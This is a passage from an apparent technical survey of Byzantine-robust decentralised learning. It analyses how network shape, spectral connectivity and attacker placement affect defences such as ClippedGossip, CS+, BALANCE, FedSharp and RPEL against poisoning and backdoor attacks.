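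The agreement between theory and experiment is encouraging, but the experiments test only four attacks. A rule that withstands them at b = 8 or more doesn't contradict the theorem, because the proof uses a different attack, in which malicious participants tell each honest group that its own value is right.

### A torus exactly at the limit

Raynal and colleagues showed that one attacker could take over all the models on a three-by-three torus protected by ClippedGossip. The calculations in this subsection, which don't come from any of the papers, show that this network lies exactly at the theoretical limit.

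On the torus, every participant is a neighbour of the two others in its row and the two others in its column. Remove the attacker, then give the value +1 to the two honest peers in its row, −1 to the two in its column, and 0 to the remaining four. For each peer, the Laplacian multiplies its value by its number of honest neighbours and subtracts those neighbours' values:

- **A peer in the attacker's row** has three honest neighbours with values 1, 0 and 0, so the result is 3 × 1 − 1 = 2.
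- **A peer in the attacker's column** has three honest neighbours with values −1, 0 and 0, so the result is 3 × (−1) + 1 = −2.
- **Each of the other four** has neighbours with values 1, −1, 0 and 0, so the result is 0.

Every value has doubled, so 2 is an eigenvalue. The full list of eigenvalues is 0, 2, 4 − √2 (twice), 4, 4 + √2 (twice) and 6, which confirms that μ₂ = 2. Each of the attacker's neighbours has one malicious neighbour, so b = 1 and 2b = μ₂. CS+ would need μ₂ above 4.

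The same calculation for other networks with eight honest peers and one attacker gives:

| Network | μ₂ of the honest peers | Is 2b < μ₂? | Is 4b < μ₂? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Torus | 2 | No, equal | No |
| Dumbbell | 0.35 | No | No |
| Ring | 0.15 | No | No |

The takeover of ClippedGossip on the torus and the dumbbell therefore doesn't contradict these guarantees. The attack was somewhat faster on the torus, even though the torus has a higher μ₂, so the condition doesn't predict how quickly an attack will work.

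The torus also shows why a network at the limit doesn't have to fail. Any two of its participants are connected by four routes that share no intermediate peer. If everyone knows the network's layout, honest peers can send their models along all four routes. The attacker can alter only one of the four copies, so the recipient accepts the version that the other three share. Every peer then has every honest model, as on a complete network, where μ₂ is 8 and the CS+ guarantee applies. This takes many more messages and reveals each model to everyone. It doesn't work on the dumbbell, where only one honest link and the attacker connect the groups, so the recipient can't tell which of two conflicting copies is right.

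Nobody can calculate μ₂ for the honest subgraph without knowing who is malicious, but it is always at least the whole network's μ₂ minus b. The whole torus has μ₂ = 3 and b = 1, which gives a lower bound of 2, equal to the value found above. CS+ is therefore safe if the whole network's μ₂ is above 5b.

Some sparse networks pass this test. In a large random network where everyone has 12 neighbours, μ₂ is typically about 5.4, regardless of how many peers there are. In a network of a thousand peers, each peer could therefore tolerate one malicious neighbour with only 12 links instead of 999. But the attackers would have to be spread out, because the guarantee fails if any honest peer has two malicious neighbours.

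### The error that remains after training

With a server, the error floor is of the order of (f/n)G², where G² measures the spread of honest gradients. For peers who mix many times between gradient steps, the proof by Gaucher and colleagues gives an error floor of the order of

$$\frac{\delta}{\gamma\,(1-\delta)^2}\;G^2$$

(The main text of their paper omits the square on 1 − δ, but the appendix includes it.)

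On a complete network γ is 1, and with few attackers δ is about 4f/n for CS+, so the floor is of the same order as the server's. The bound grows without limit near the breakdown point, where δ approaches 1.

Sparse networks do worse. Since μ₂ = γμ_max, the ratio δ/γ equals 4(b/μ_max)/γ² for CS+, so the floor grows with 1/γ² when b/μ_max, roughly the malicious share of a peer's neighbours, stays the same. For ClippedGossip, He and colleagues found the same dependence, with a floor of order δ_max G²/γ², where δ_max is the largest malicious weight around any honest peer. The factor 1/γ² is about 2.4 for the test network with μ₂ = 16, and 100 for a network with γ = 0.1.

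These are upper bounds, and it isn't known whether the error on a sparse network has to be this large. The bound for a single round of mixing per gradient step, which is of the order of G²/(γ²(1 − δ)²), is certainly too high, because it stays above zero even without attackers, while ordinary decentralised training has no such minimum error.

The bounds are optimistic in one respect, because they assume a fixed limit on the spread of honest gradients. With a server, the breakdown point drops when that spread grows with the overall gradient, and the one-third and one-fifth figures for peers don't include this drop.

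### Older conditions and new ones

By 2012, before anyone used μ₂ for this purpose, control theorists had a different test for networks. They built it for a rule in which each peer discards up to F values above its own and up to F below, then averages the rest. F is the largest number of malicious neighbours that any honest peer may have. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues analysed the rule in a 2013 journal article.

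*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) describes networks in which this rule fails even though peers have many neighbours. Suppose two fully connected groups hold different values, and each peer has one neighbour in the other group. With F = 1, every peer discards the only value it receives from the other group, so the groups never agree, even if everyone is honest.

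The test is therefore based on links between groups. A network is s-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of peers, at least one group has a member with s or more neighbours outside that group. (This describes a network, whereas r-robustness describes an algorithm.) The 2012 paper shows that honest peers reach agreement if the network is (2F + 1)-robust. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) adds that they fail to reach agreement in some 2F-robust networks.

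According to *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025), a complete network of n participants has robustness n/2, rounded up, which is the highest possible for a network of that size. It therefore passes the test when n is greater than 4F, meaning that fewer than a quarter of participants are malicious. The nine-person torus fails with F = 1 because it would have to be 3-robust. If the two groups are two of its rows, each participant in them has only two neighbours outside their own row.

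The older test is closely related to μ₂. *Robustness and Algebraic Connectivity of Random Interdependent Networks* (2015) shows that a network's robustness is at least its isoperimetric constant, which is the smallest number of outgoing links per member among all groups of up to half the peers. That constant is at least μ₂/2 by a standard inequality, so any network with μ₂ above 4F is (2F + 1)-robust. This condition is close to the one for CS+, which requires μ₂ for the whole network to exceed 5b.

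The older guarantee is weaker, however, because it only ensures that peers agree on a value within the range of the honest starting values, which may be far from the average. If the honest peers hold 0, 3, 6 and 9, they could agree on 9. *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes* (Sundaram and Gharesifard, 2016) extends the approach from averaging to optimisation with a single parameter. Honest peers end up between the lowest and highest of their individual optima. The paper also proves that no algorithm can both find the exact optimum whenever there are no attackers and resist carefully designed attacks.

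For models with many parameters, the natural extension is to keep the result within the convex hull of the honest models, which is the set of their possible weighted averages. Gaucher and colleagues note that iterative methods need at least (d + 2)f + 1 participants to do this, where d is the number of parameters and f is the number of attackers. With a million parameters, tolerating one attacker would require more than a million participants. Their own definition avoids this problem because it only requires the average squared distance to fall.

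*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) studies peers who combine rankings and gives a lower bound on the breakdown point after each round. The bound rises as honest peers mix and falls as contamination from attackers spreads. Once mixing is complete, full contamination halves the bound, so the early rounds bring most of the benefit only if mixing is faster than contamination.

*Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) tries to eliminate the error floor. Peers use statistical evidence to identify malicious neighbours and cut their links to them. Training can then reach the exact optimum if the honest peers remain strongly connected. Part of the proof covers networks in which each honest peer also loses some links to other honest peers at random. The method can't work against an attacker who perfectly imitates an honest participant with unusual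 data, so exact convergence requires assumptions that exclude such attackers.

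## How much do network shape and attacker position matter in experiments?

Experiments confirm that the same attackers can do little harm in some network positions and a great deal in others. But few experiments also test federated learning under the same attack, so most only compare decentralised networks with each other.

### Attackers on the hubs

In *Impact of Network Topology on Byzantine Resilience in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Bhattacharya, Helo and Siegel (2024) took rules designed for a server and tested them on networks of 128 peers. Each peer trained on 250 MNIST images and used Krum or the geometric median to combine its neighbours' models. Malicious peers sent random numbers instead of a model. Both rules should easily reject such crude updates as long as most of a peer's neighbours are honest.

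One of the networks was scale-free, meaning that it grows one peer at a time and new peers are more likely to link to peers that already have many links. This produces a few highly connected hubs. The other was a small-world network, a ring of near neighbours with a few links rewired to distant peers. When the attackers were placed at random, the two networks gave nearly identical results. Bhattacharya and colleagues then put the attackers on the biggest hubs of the scale-free network, and at one end of every rewired link in the small-world network.

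| Attackers' positions | Malicious share | Accuracy with Krum | Accuracy with geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, either network | 30% | 87% | Similar |
| Biggest hubs, scale-free | 5% | 95% | 97% |
| Biggest hubs, scale-free | 15% | 89% | 89% |
| Biggest hubs, scale-free | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| Rewired links, small-world | 27% | 78% | 80% |

Attackers who controlled the best-connected 25% of peers did far more damage than attackers who controlled a random 30%, because hubs have a disproportionate share of the links. In a standard approximation for large scale-free networks, the best-connected fraction q of peers accounts for about √q of honest peers' links. Hubs making up 5%, 15% and 25% of the network therefore supply about 22%, 39% and 50% of the models that honest peers receive, and neither rule works once half of those models are malicious.

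Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that small-world networks withstand well-placed attackers better than scale-free ones do. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they report small-world accuracy with 27% malicious peers as 78% to 80% in one place and above 90% in another. They also attribute the failures to network sparsity without testing a complete network or a server. Some of their small-world runs had 50% or 61% malicious peers, which is too many even for a server to withstand.

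*Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023) also found a scale-free network the most vulnerable of three types when 60 peers learned to recognise digits. But the scale-free network had 576 links, compared with 360 in the small-world network and 166 in the random one, so its hubs may not be the only reason. On CIFAR-10, with 30 peers, the backdoor took hold faster in both the scale-free and random networks than in the small-world one.

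### The same attackers with different links

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* allows a cleaner comparison because every network in the next table had 20 peers, four of them malicious. The peers trained on MNIST and used the trimmed mean. Attackers either sent random noise or used the Trim attack, which is designed to shift the trimmed mean as far as possible. The table gives the highest error rate among honest peers.

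| Network | Links between a malicious and an honest peer | Noise | Trim attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16% | 13% | 39% |
| Random | 22% | 13% | 55% |
| Random | 32% | 13% | 87% |
| Complete | 34% | 13% | 88% |
| Ring | Not given | 90% | 90% |

Of these networks, the complete network is the most like a central server. Against the Trim attack, it did much worse than the random network in the first row, where the attackers had fewer links to honest peers. Missing links can therefore protect honest peers if they are links to attackers. Even so, an error of 39% was worse than the 29% of the peer with the highest error when everyone trained alone.

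On the ring, noise alone ruined at least one peer. For each malicious neighbour a peer has, the rule drops the highest and lowest remaining values. A peer with two neighbours, one malicious, would drop both values it receives and have nothing left to average, so a different rule might do better on the ring.

### Choosing positions as a set

Syros and colleagues compared backdoor attacks from random positions with attacks from central ones, such as the peers with the most links, using three attackers among 60 peers. When the models' accuracy on clean images was between 90% and 93%, the backdoor was about twice as successful from central positions as from random ones. By the time accuracy had reached 97%, it worked almost every time from any position.

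Central peers are often close together, so attackers placed there may mostly reach the same neighbours. Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues therefore tried spreading attackers out in *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025). Their method, MaxSpAN-FL, draws a region around each peer containing its share of the network, picks the first attacker at random, then repeatedly adds the peer whose region overlaps least with the regions of those already chosen. A later version also lets attackers move towards more central peers. It did the most damage on most of the networks they tested, typically beating the alternatives by 14.5% to 46.2%. Choosing only central peers worked well on small networks but less well as networks grew.

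Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, replace these rules of thumb with a score based on the mixing matrix W. If B is the set of attackers and H the set of honest peers, the score over T rounds is

$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\sum_{k\in B}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(W^t)_{ik}$$

The entry (W^t)_ik is the weight of peer k's message at peer i after exactly t rounds of mixing. The score adds these weights over all rounds and attackers, then averages the totals over the honest peers. Computing it requires no training runs and no knowledge of the attack.

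In a path of four peers, A–B–C–D, where every link has a weight of one third, a lone attacker at B supplies a third of A's average and a third of C's in the first round, and nothing to D. The average exposure of the three honest peers is (1/3 + 1/3 + 0)/3, or 0.22. After two rounds of mixing, B's original update has a weight of 1/3 at A, 2/9 at C and 1/9 at D, which again averages 0.22. The score for two rounds is the sum of these averages, 0.44.

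| Attackers | First round | Second round | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| A and B | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| B and C | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| B and D | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.94 |

A single attacker does best at B or C, but two attackers at B and C use part of their influence on each other. B and D are a better pair of positions, although a single attacker at D is as weak as one at A.

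With a server, every entry of W^t is 1/n, so m attackers among n participants score Tm/n wherever they are. For the path, this formula would give 0.5 for one attacker and 1 for two, higher than any score in the table. Sparse networks can exceed the server's score only slightly. If W is symmetric, the attackers' average influence contributes Tm/n, and each pattern of disagreement with eigenvalue λ subtracts a multiple of λ + λ² + … + λ^T, a sum that is never below −1. The score is therefore at most (T + 1)m/n, which is what the attackers would score with a server after one more round.

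Gabrielli and Tolomei don't derive this limit, but it matters for the comparison with federated learning. By their measure, an attacker who chooses the best positions on a sparse network gains little or nothing over a malicious client in federated learning, who needs no special position. However, the score is an average, so it doesn't show how much exposure varies between peers.

### What the best positions achieved

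Gabrielli and Tolomei tested the score on MNIST with 50 peers, five of them malicious, for 30 rounds. There are more than two million ways to choose five peers from 50, so they picked attackers one at a time, each time adding the peer that raised the score most. They then swapped attackers for honest peers as long as a swap raised the score further. On the path A–B–C–D, this search would start with B or C, then add the peer at the far end.

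The experiments used six types of network, averaging about four to five links per peer. Honest peers used plain averaging and had similar data. In one attack, the malicious peers all added the same large, fixed error to their models. In the other, they trained normally but added a white square to 20% of their images and labelled those images as zeros. Backdoor success is the share of non-zero digits that honest peers' models classify as zero when the square is present.

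| Network | Accuracy lost: random positions | Accuracy lost: optimised | Backdoor success: random | Most links | Spread out | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of ten tight groups | 18.2 | 21.2 | 38.6% | 37.0% | 42.7% | 44.0% |
| Ten tight groups with more cross-links | 19.8 | 20.8 | 41.4% | 39.1% | 46.0% | 45.3% |
| Scale-free | 14.1 | 20.5 | 19.7% | 49.6% | 34.3% | 59.5% |
| Five communities | 16.1 | 21.3 | 27.2% | 56.0% | 29.7% | 64.7% |
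| Core and periphery | 13.1 | 20.8 | 17.0% | 50.4% | 31.9% | 60.6% |
| Links between nearby peers | 15.2 | 20.6 | 32.3% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 48.9% |

Attacker position made the most difference on networks with well-connected peers. On the scale-free network, using optimised rather than random positions raised the accuracy loss from 14.1 to 20.5 percentage points and tripled the backdoor's success. On the two networks made of tight groups, where peers have similar numbers of links, random positions were nearly as effective as optimised ones. All results are averages over five runs.

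Placing attackers at the peers with the most links worked well in networks with hubs, while spreading them out worked well in networks without hubs. Optimised positions were the best or close to it in every case. The spread-out positions' lead in the second row is well within the margin of error.

When the attackers' positions were optimised, accuracy fell by almost the same amount on all six networks, between 20.5 and 21.3 points. That would be expected if good positions brought the attackers close to the limit on the score, which is the same for all six. If so, a server using plain averaging should lose about as much accuracy, but Gabrielli and Tolomei didn't test one.

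The score also helps explain why position mattered less as training went on in the experiments by Syros and colleagues. As t grows, every entry of W^t approaches 1/n, so an attacker eventually has the same influence on every participant, whatever its position. An attacker in a good position reaches that influence sooner, which matters more over 30 rounds than over several hundred.

### BALANCE with the attackers moved

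The same search produced a much larger effect against BALANCE, the defence proposed in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*. Each peer tests its neighbours' models against its own. After local training in round t of T, peer i accepts the model of peer j if

$$\|x_i-x_j\| \le \gamma\,e^{-\kappa t/T}\,\|x_i\|$$

Each peer ignores neighbours' models that differ too much from its own, averages the rest, and mixes that average with its own model, which gets a weight of α. The default settings are γ = 0.3, κ = 1 and α = 0.5. A neighbour's model may therefore differ from the peer's own by up to 30% of its length at the start of training and 11% at the end. Peers don't need to know how many of their neighbours are malicious.

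In the original tests of BALANCE, with four attackers among 20 peers, the worst-off honest peer's error on MNIST stayed between 10% and 12% on every network, even a ring. Under the Dissensus attack, that error was 10% with BALANCE and 91% with ClippedGossip. Backdoor attacks succeeded about 1% of the time, but those attackers multiplied their models by 20 before sending them, which made the models easy to catch with a distance test.

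The proof for BALANCE doesn't explain results this good. For ordinary neural networks, it bounds the average squared length of the gradient, and attackers add 4γρψ(1 − α)/η to this bound. Here ρ is the maximum length of a gradient, ψ is the maximum length of a model, η is the learning rate, and γ and α are BALANCE's settings. The squared length can never exceed ρ², so the bound is informative only if it is below ρ². With the default settings and the learning rate of 0.0003 used for MNIST, that is possible only if gradients can be more than 2,000 times as long as the model.

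Gabrielli and Tolomei repeated the tests on the original ring and one of the original random networks, using a backdoor attack in which attackers don't enlarge their models. They first left the four attackers where the BALANCE experiments had put them, then moved them to optimised positions. The table gives the backdoor's average success among honest peers.

| Network | Original positions | Optimised positions |
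|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.2% | 99.8% |
| Ring | 16.0% | 82.4% |

Only the positions changed between the two columns, so the effect of position is clear. How BALANCE would perform with its default settings is less clear, because Gabrielli and Tolomei used much looser ones (γ = 1.5, κ = 0.5 and α = 0.25). With these settings, the test accepted differences of up to 150% of a model's length at the start of training and 91% at the end. A model with every parameter set to zero would pass for the first 81% of training, but would never pass with the default settings.

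Gabrielli and Tolomei also found that the backdoor was sometimes more successful with BALANCE than with plain averaging. They suggest that rejecting some models gives more influence to any malicious models that are accepted. With their settings, a peer on a ring normally gives each of its two neighbours' models a weight of 0.375. If it rejects the honest neighbour's model and accepts the malicious one, the malicious model's weight doubles to 0.75.

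These results cast doubt on published claims of robustness that are based on a single set of attacker positions. Four attackers can occupy 4,845 different sets of positions among 20 peers, and a defence that works for one set may fail for another. Gabrielli and Tolomei reviewed earlier papers and found no common practice for placing attackers. Some papers chose attackers at random, some picked positions for a particular demonstration, and one used the last peers on the list.

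Tests that optimise the attacker's placement can be too pessimistic, because they assume that the attacker knows the whole network and can compromise any peer. But partial knowledge may be enough. In experiments by Syros and colleagues, an attacker who could see only 20% of the network reached 98% backdoor success by the end of training, compared with 99% for one who saw all of it. The guarantees by Gaucher and colleagues hold for every placement that gives no honest peer more than b malicious neighbours, however the attacker chose it.

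### Defences for peers with bad neighbours

A peer can protect itself from attackers in harmful positions by relying more on its own training. Syros and colleagues let peers clip their neighbours' updates to a length of 0.1 but their own to a length of 1. With 10% of peers malicious, this reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero after 200 rounds, with 96% accuracy on clean images. The trimmed mean didn't stop the backdoor at all. A single clipping length of 0.25 for all updates reduced its success rate only to 40% and greatly reduced accuracy. Syros and colleagues haven't tested an attacker who adapts to the two limits.

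Another option is to give every peer so many sources that attackers can't surround it, wherever they are. *FedSharp* (Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues, 2026) does this on a ring of 100 peers, 33 of them malicious. The peers take turns to train, and each sends its model to the next 66 peers, so every peer has models from 66 predecessors, at least 33 of them honest. In Basil, an older method the paper uses for comparison, each peer sends its model to only the next ten. Ten attackers in a row could then cut off the next peer from every honest model.

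A FedSharp peer first rejects models that differ from the median of all 66 mainly in a few parameters. It tests the others on its own data, averages the 33 with the lowest loss, and trains from that average. The first step targets attackers who send the average honest model with one parameter greatly changed, since such a change might hardly affect the loss. An attacker could get past this step by spreading the change over more parameters. About 630 of roughly 90,000 would be enough for the MNIST model, although the peer might still reject the altered model after testing it on its own data.

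On MNIST, FedSharp reached 93.5% to 94.9% accuracy, compared with 29.4% to 38.1% for Basil. Most of that gap has little to do with malicious peers. Sinha and colleagues also simulated noisy radio links, and Basil deteriorated in much the same way without attackers. They placed the attackers at random, so the experiment didn't test the worst positions the guarantee covers. In the worst case, half of the 66 models are malicious, so the median isn't reliable. Adding a 67th predecessor would fix this.

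FedSharp also loses most of the reduction in communication that a sparse network offers. With 100 peers, it sends 6,600 models per round, compared with 9,900 on a complete network and 200 with a server. Its results are therefore weak evidence about rings where peers receive models only from their immediate neighbours.

### When distance contains the harm

Gabrielli and Tolomei found that one attacker's backdoor weakened after some links on an ordinary ring with plain averaging. A poisoned server model reaches every client at once. The backdoor can still fade over time if the server samples clients, because some rounds then include no attacker.

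A simple model shows who gains from distance. Suppose 49 honest participants would all end up at 0 without an attack, and one attacker always sends 1. After each round of averaging, honest training removes 10% of a participant's distance from 0. With a server, every client settles at 0.15. On a ring with weights of one third, the values depend on distance:

| Links from the attacker | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
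|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value on the ring | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.003 |

On the ring, the six peers within three links of the attacker do worse than they would with a server, and the other 43 do better. The average is 0.05 on the ring and 0.15 with the server.

The safer design depends on how much contamination is needed to do harm. A backdoor that starts to work at 0.1 affects all 49 clients but only eight peers, while one that starts to work at 0.2 affects four peers and no clients. Sparse links therefore protect most participants when a little contamination is enough, but expose the attacker's neighbours when more is needed.

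This protection depends on honest training pulling models back and on a limit to the size of updates. Without that limit, an attacker could send an update about 170 times as large and move the model of a peer ten links away as far as it now moves its neighbours' models. A limit may not be enough, since the state-override attack spread through whole networks despite clipping.

Several attackers can also spread out so that no honest peer is far from one. If four attackers are evenly spaced on a ring of 20 peers, every honest peer is within two links of an attacker. If the four are side by side, only two honest peers have a malicious neighbour, and the farthest are eight links from the nearest attacker.

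### The missing server

None of the placement studies ran a server under the same attack, and neither did Bhattacharya and colleagues or Sinha and colleagues. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* gives a server's error only without attackers, when it was 9%, compared with 10% for the worst-off peer. The main experiments that do include a server comparison are *DART*, the noisy attack by Raynal and colleagues, and the tests by Sabella and colleagues. Sabella and colleagues come closest to testing position with a server for comparison, although they used bad data instead of a deliberate attack.

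Comparing against federated learning would add few runs to a study of attacker placement. If all clients take part in every round and have similar data, an attacker's position makes no difference when a server combines the updates, so one set of runs could serve as the baseline for every network and every choice of attackers.

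## Does drawing new neighbours at random each round close the gap?

An attacker's position gives it lasting power only if its neighbours stay the same. If every peer draws new neighbours at random each round, no position is better than another, and an attacker can't stay next to a chosen victim. Random draws help even when everyone is honest, because they remove bottlenecks. In *Epidemic Learning* (de Vos, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023), 96 peers trained on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 rounds. They reached 65.3% accuracy with random draws, 63.4% on a fixed random network, and 61.8% on a fixed network of two groups joined by only two links.

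That method used plain averaging, so one attacker could ruin it. In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui adapted it to withstand attackers and called the result Robust Pull-based Epidemic Learning (RPEL).

### Pulling models instead of pushing them

In each round of RPEL, an honest peer does the following:

1. It computes a gradient on a random sample of its own data and blends it into a running average of its earlier gradients. This average, called momentum, smooths out random noise.
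2. It moves its model one step against that average.
3. It picks s other peers at random and asks them for their models.
4. It combines those s models and its own with a robust rule, and starts the next round from the result.

The robust rule in the experiments was nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean, which also did well at a server.

The third step is the main change. In the original method, each peer pushes its model to s random recipients, but an attacker can ignore that limit and push to everyone. If 100 of 1,000 peers are malicious and s is 15, an honest peer receives about 13.5 honest models per round and up to 100 malicious ones. De Vos and colleagues suggest that an overloaded peer could ignore models beyond a fixed number, but attackers could fill that quota by sending first. When peers pull instead, an attacker can reach only those that ask it for a model, and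 an honest peer in this example pulls from 1.5 attackers on average.

Pulling has its own drawbacks. A sender no longer decides who sees its model, so an attacker can request the model of every honest peer. Attackers can also delay their replies to slow everyone down. El Mrini and colleagues exclude such delays by assuming that all peers work synchronously and that honest peers always answer promptly, so a late reply would reveal an attacker.

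### The unluckiest draw of the whole run

A robust rule has to cope with the worst draw as well as the average one. If b of n peers are malicious, the number of attackers that an honest peer draws follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement:

$$P(k \text{ attackers}) = \frac{\binom{b}{k}\binom{n-1-b}{s-k}}{\binom{n-1}{s}}$$

Let b̂ be a number such that, with high probability, no honest peer draws more than b̂ malicious neighbours in any round. Each peer combines s + 1 models, including its own, so the effective malicious fraction is b̂/(s + 1).

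With 100 peers, ten of them malicious, and s = 15, the 90 honest peers make 18,000 draws in 200 rounds. A single draw has a chance of about 1 in 24,500 of containing seven or more attackers, so there is a 52% chance that somebody makes such a draw during the run. The chance that anybody ever draws eight or more is only 2.6%. El Mrini and colleagues therefore set b̂ to 7, which gives an effective malicious fraction of 7/16. They used the same approach for their other tests:

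| Peers | Malicious | Models drawn, s | Average malicious share of s + 1 models | b̂ | Effective malicious fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 15 | 9% | 7 | 7/16 = 0.44 |
| 30 | 6 | 15 | 19% | 6 | 6/16 = 0.38 |
| 20 | 3 | 6 | 14% | 3 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| 20 | 3 | 19 (everyone) | 15% | 3 | 3/20 = 0.15 |

In the smaller networks, b̂ equals the total number of attackers because honest peers regularly draw all of them. With 30 peers, this happens in one draw in 95.

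A server that samples its clients has the same problem but makes only one draw per round. If it sampled 16 of the 100 participants in the first row, allowing for six attackers would be enough in 98.7% of runs. The peers make 90 times as many draws but have to allow for only one more attacker, because the chance of a draw falls quickly as the number of attackers in it rises. The peers' disadvantage is much larger compared with a server that includes every participant in each round, where the malicious share is always 10%.

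A bad draw also does less damage without a server. If attackers outnumber honest models in one peer's draw, they can at first ruin only that peer's model, not one that everybody shares. The peer can recover in the next round because its damaged model is only one of 16 inputs to the robust rule.

### How RPEL performed

El Mrini and colleagues tested RPEL against three attacks developed for federated learning. The attackers knew which honest models each victim had drawn and could send each victim a different malicious model. On MNIST, RPEL reached very high accuracy in both networks. On CIFAR-10, with 20 peers and s = 6, it reached nearly 75%.

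On CIFAR-10, drawing six peers at random gave about the same accuracy under these attacks as drawing all 19 others, and required transferring 120 models per round instead of 380. Six draws might do worse against other attacks, because the effective malicious fraction was almost three times as high as with all 19. The peers' data were also fairly similar in this test, although RPEL still performed well when El Mrini and colleagues made the data vary more between peers.

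They then compared RPEL with ClippedGossip, CS+ and GTS on fixed random networks. Each network had ns/2 links, each carrying one model in each direction, so it sent as many models as RPEL. RPEL was much more robust, especially when s was small, and its worst-off honest peer consistently did better. This held under both Dissensus and an attack that hides within the normal spread of honest updates.

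Some of that advantage comes from how El Mrini and colleagues set up the comparison. The fixed-network rules need a limit on each peer's malicious neighbours, and they used b̂, which is high enough to cover unlucky draws among thousands. A fixed network is drawn only once, so a lower limit is usually enough. With 100 peers, ten attackers and exactly 15 neighbours each, a limit of five would be enough in 94% of networks, while b̂ is seven. With a limit of seven, CS+ clips 14 of a peer's 15 neighbours, rather than the ten it would clip with a limit of five, so the peer learns less from honest neighbours.

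The fixed networks were also hard cases for these rules. Under Gaucher and colleagues' condition, a large random network with 15 neighbours per peer can tolerate only one malicious neighbour per peer. However, El Mrini and colleagues placed the attackers at random, which favours the fixed networks. RPEL gives the same protection wherever the attackers are, and it would still work if different peers turned malicious in each round.

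### How far the guarantee reaches

For a rule whose κ is proportional to the effective malicious fraction, El Mrini and colleagues proved that the average squared gradient at every honest peer is, with high probability, of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(\hat b+1)\,\sigma^2}{(s+1)\,T}} \;+\; \frac{\hat b+1}{s+1}\,G^2$$

Here σ² measures the noise from sampling training examples. The first term goes to zero over a long run, and the second is the error floor. If s is large enough, b̂/(s + 1) is of the same order as b/n, so the floor is of the same order as the server's.

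They also showed how large s has to be. For T rounds, |H| honest peers, a malicious share of β = b/n and a success probability of p, it is enough that

$$s \ge 2 + \left\lceil M \ln\frac{4T|H|}{1-p}\right\rceil, \qquad M = \max\left(\frac{3}{\beta},\ \frac{4}{(1-2\beta)^2}\right)$$

The number of models each peer must draw grows logarithmically with the size of the network, so n peers send about n log n models per round in total instead of n². With 10% of peers malicious, making the network ten times larger would require each peer to draw only 69 more models.

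But the formula requires a large s even for small networks. For 100 peers, 200 rounds and p = 0.99, it gives s = 476, which is more than the number of peers. For 100,000 peers, it gives 683. El Mrini and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical conditions can require a very large s, and choose s by simulation instead. In their simulation with 100,000 peers, 10,000 of them malicious, 30 draws were enough for every honest peer to have an honest majority throughout 200 rounds. An exact calculation gives this outcome a probability of about 94%.

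An honest majority isn't enough for the convergence theorem. The proof uses a test from Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead*: each round must shrink the spread of the honest models. El Mrini and colleagues show that RPEL passes if

$$\kappa + \frac{1}{\hat h} < \frac{1}{6}, \qquad \hat h = s+1-\hat b$$

where ĥ is the number of honest models that every peer can count on. No rule can have a κ below b̂/(s + 1 − 2b̂), so the condition can hold only if the effective malicious fraction is below one eighth.

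None of the experiments in the table meet the theorem's condition. Even with the best possible rule, κ would be at least 3.5 for the network of 100 peers, 1.5 for the network of 30, and 3 for the network of 20 with six draws. Drawing everyone on CIFAR-10 still gives 0.21, which is above the limit of one sixth. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the good results, but they don't contradict it, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and most draws contain far fewer than b̂ attackers.

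For 100,000 peers with 10% malicious, different goals require very different numbers of draws:

| Models drawn by each peer | What this achieves | Models sent per round |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | An honest majority in every draw, in about 94% of runs | 3 million |
| 683 | An effective malicious fraction of about 18% | 68 million |
| More than 5,000 | An effective malicious fraction below one eighth | More than 500 million |
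| 99,999 | Exchange with everyone | 10 billion |

A server would send and receive 200,000 models. Even the third row assumes a rule with the smallest possible κ, and the proven κ of the trimmed mean is already five times too high when 10% of the models are malicious.

The error floor also matches the server's only up to a large constant. For a very large network with an effective malicious fraction of 5% and an ideal rule, the theorem's constants put the floor at about 770 G², whereas the bound for a server with the same κ is 0.22 G². The real difference is almost certainly far smaller, because the proof for peers is loose. Even with no attackers, it leaves a floor of the order of G²/(s + 1), although de Vos and colleagues proved that random averaging has no such floor when everyone is honest. The theorem does show that the floor falls in proportion to the malicious share, as it does with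 a server.

### When attackers influence the draw

These calculations assume that every peer can contact every other and draws its neighbours at random from the full list. That is realistic for twenty hospitals with an agreed list of members. Each hospital can make its own random choices, and an attacker cannot bias them.

In a very large network with changing membership, no peer has a complete list of the others. Peers instead learn one another's names through a peer-sampling protocol, and *SecureCyclon* (2023) points out that such protocols are easy to bias because they rely on cooperation. Pulling models therefore protects a peer less than it seems to, because attackers who can't push models to it can still send it names and so influence whom it asks for models.

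Brahms, an early protocol designed to resist this, gives each peer a short list of names called a view. The peer rebuilds its view every round from three sources: names that others push to it, names from the views of peers it contacts, and a random sample of all the distinct names it has seen. Attackers can push their names evenly across peers and answer every request for a view with a list of attackers. Repeating a name improves its chances in the first two sources but not in the random sample.

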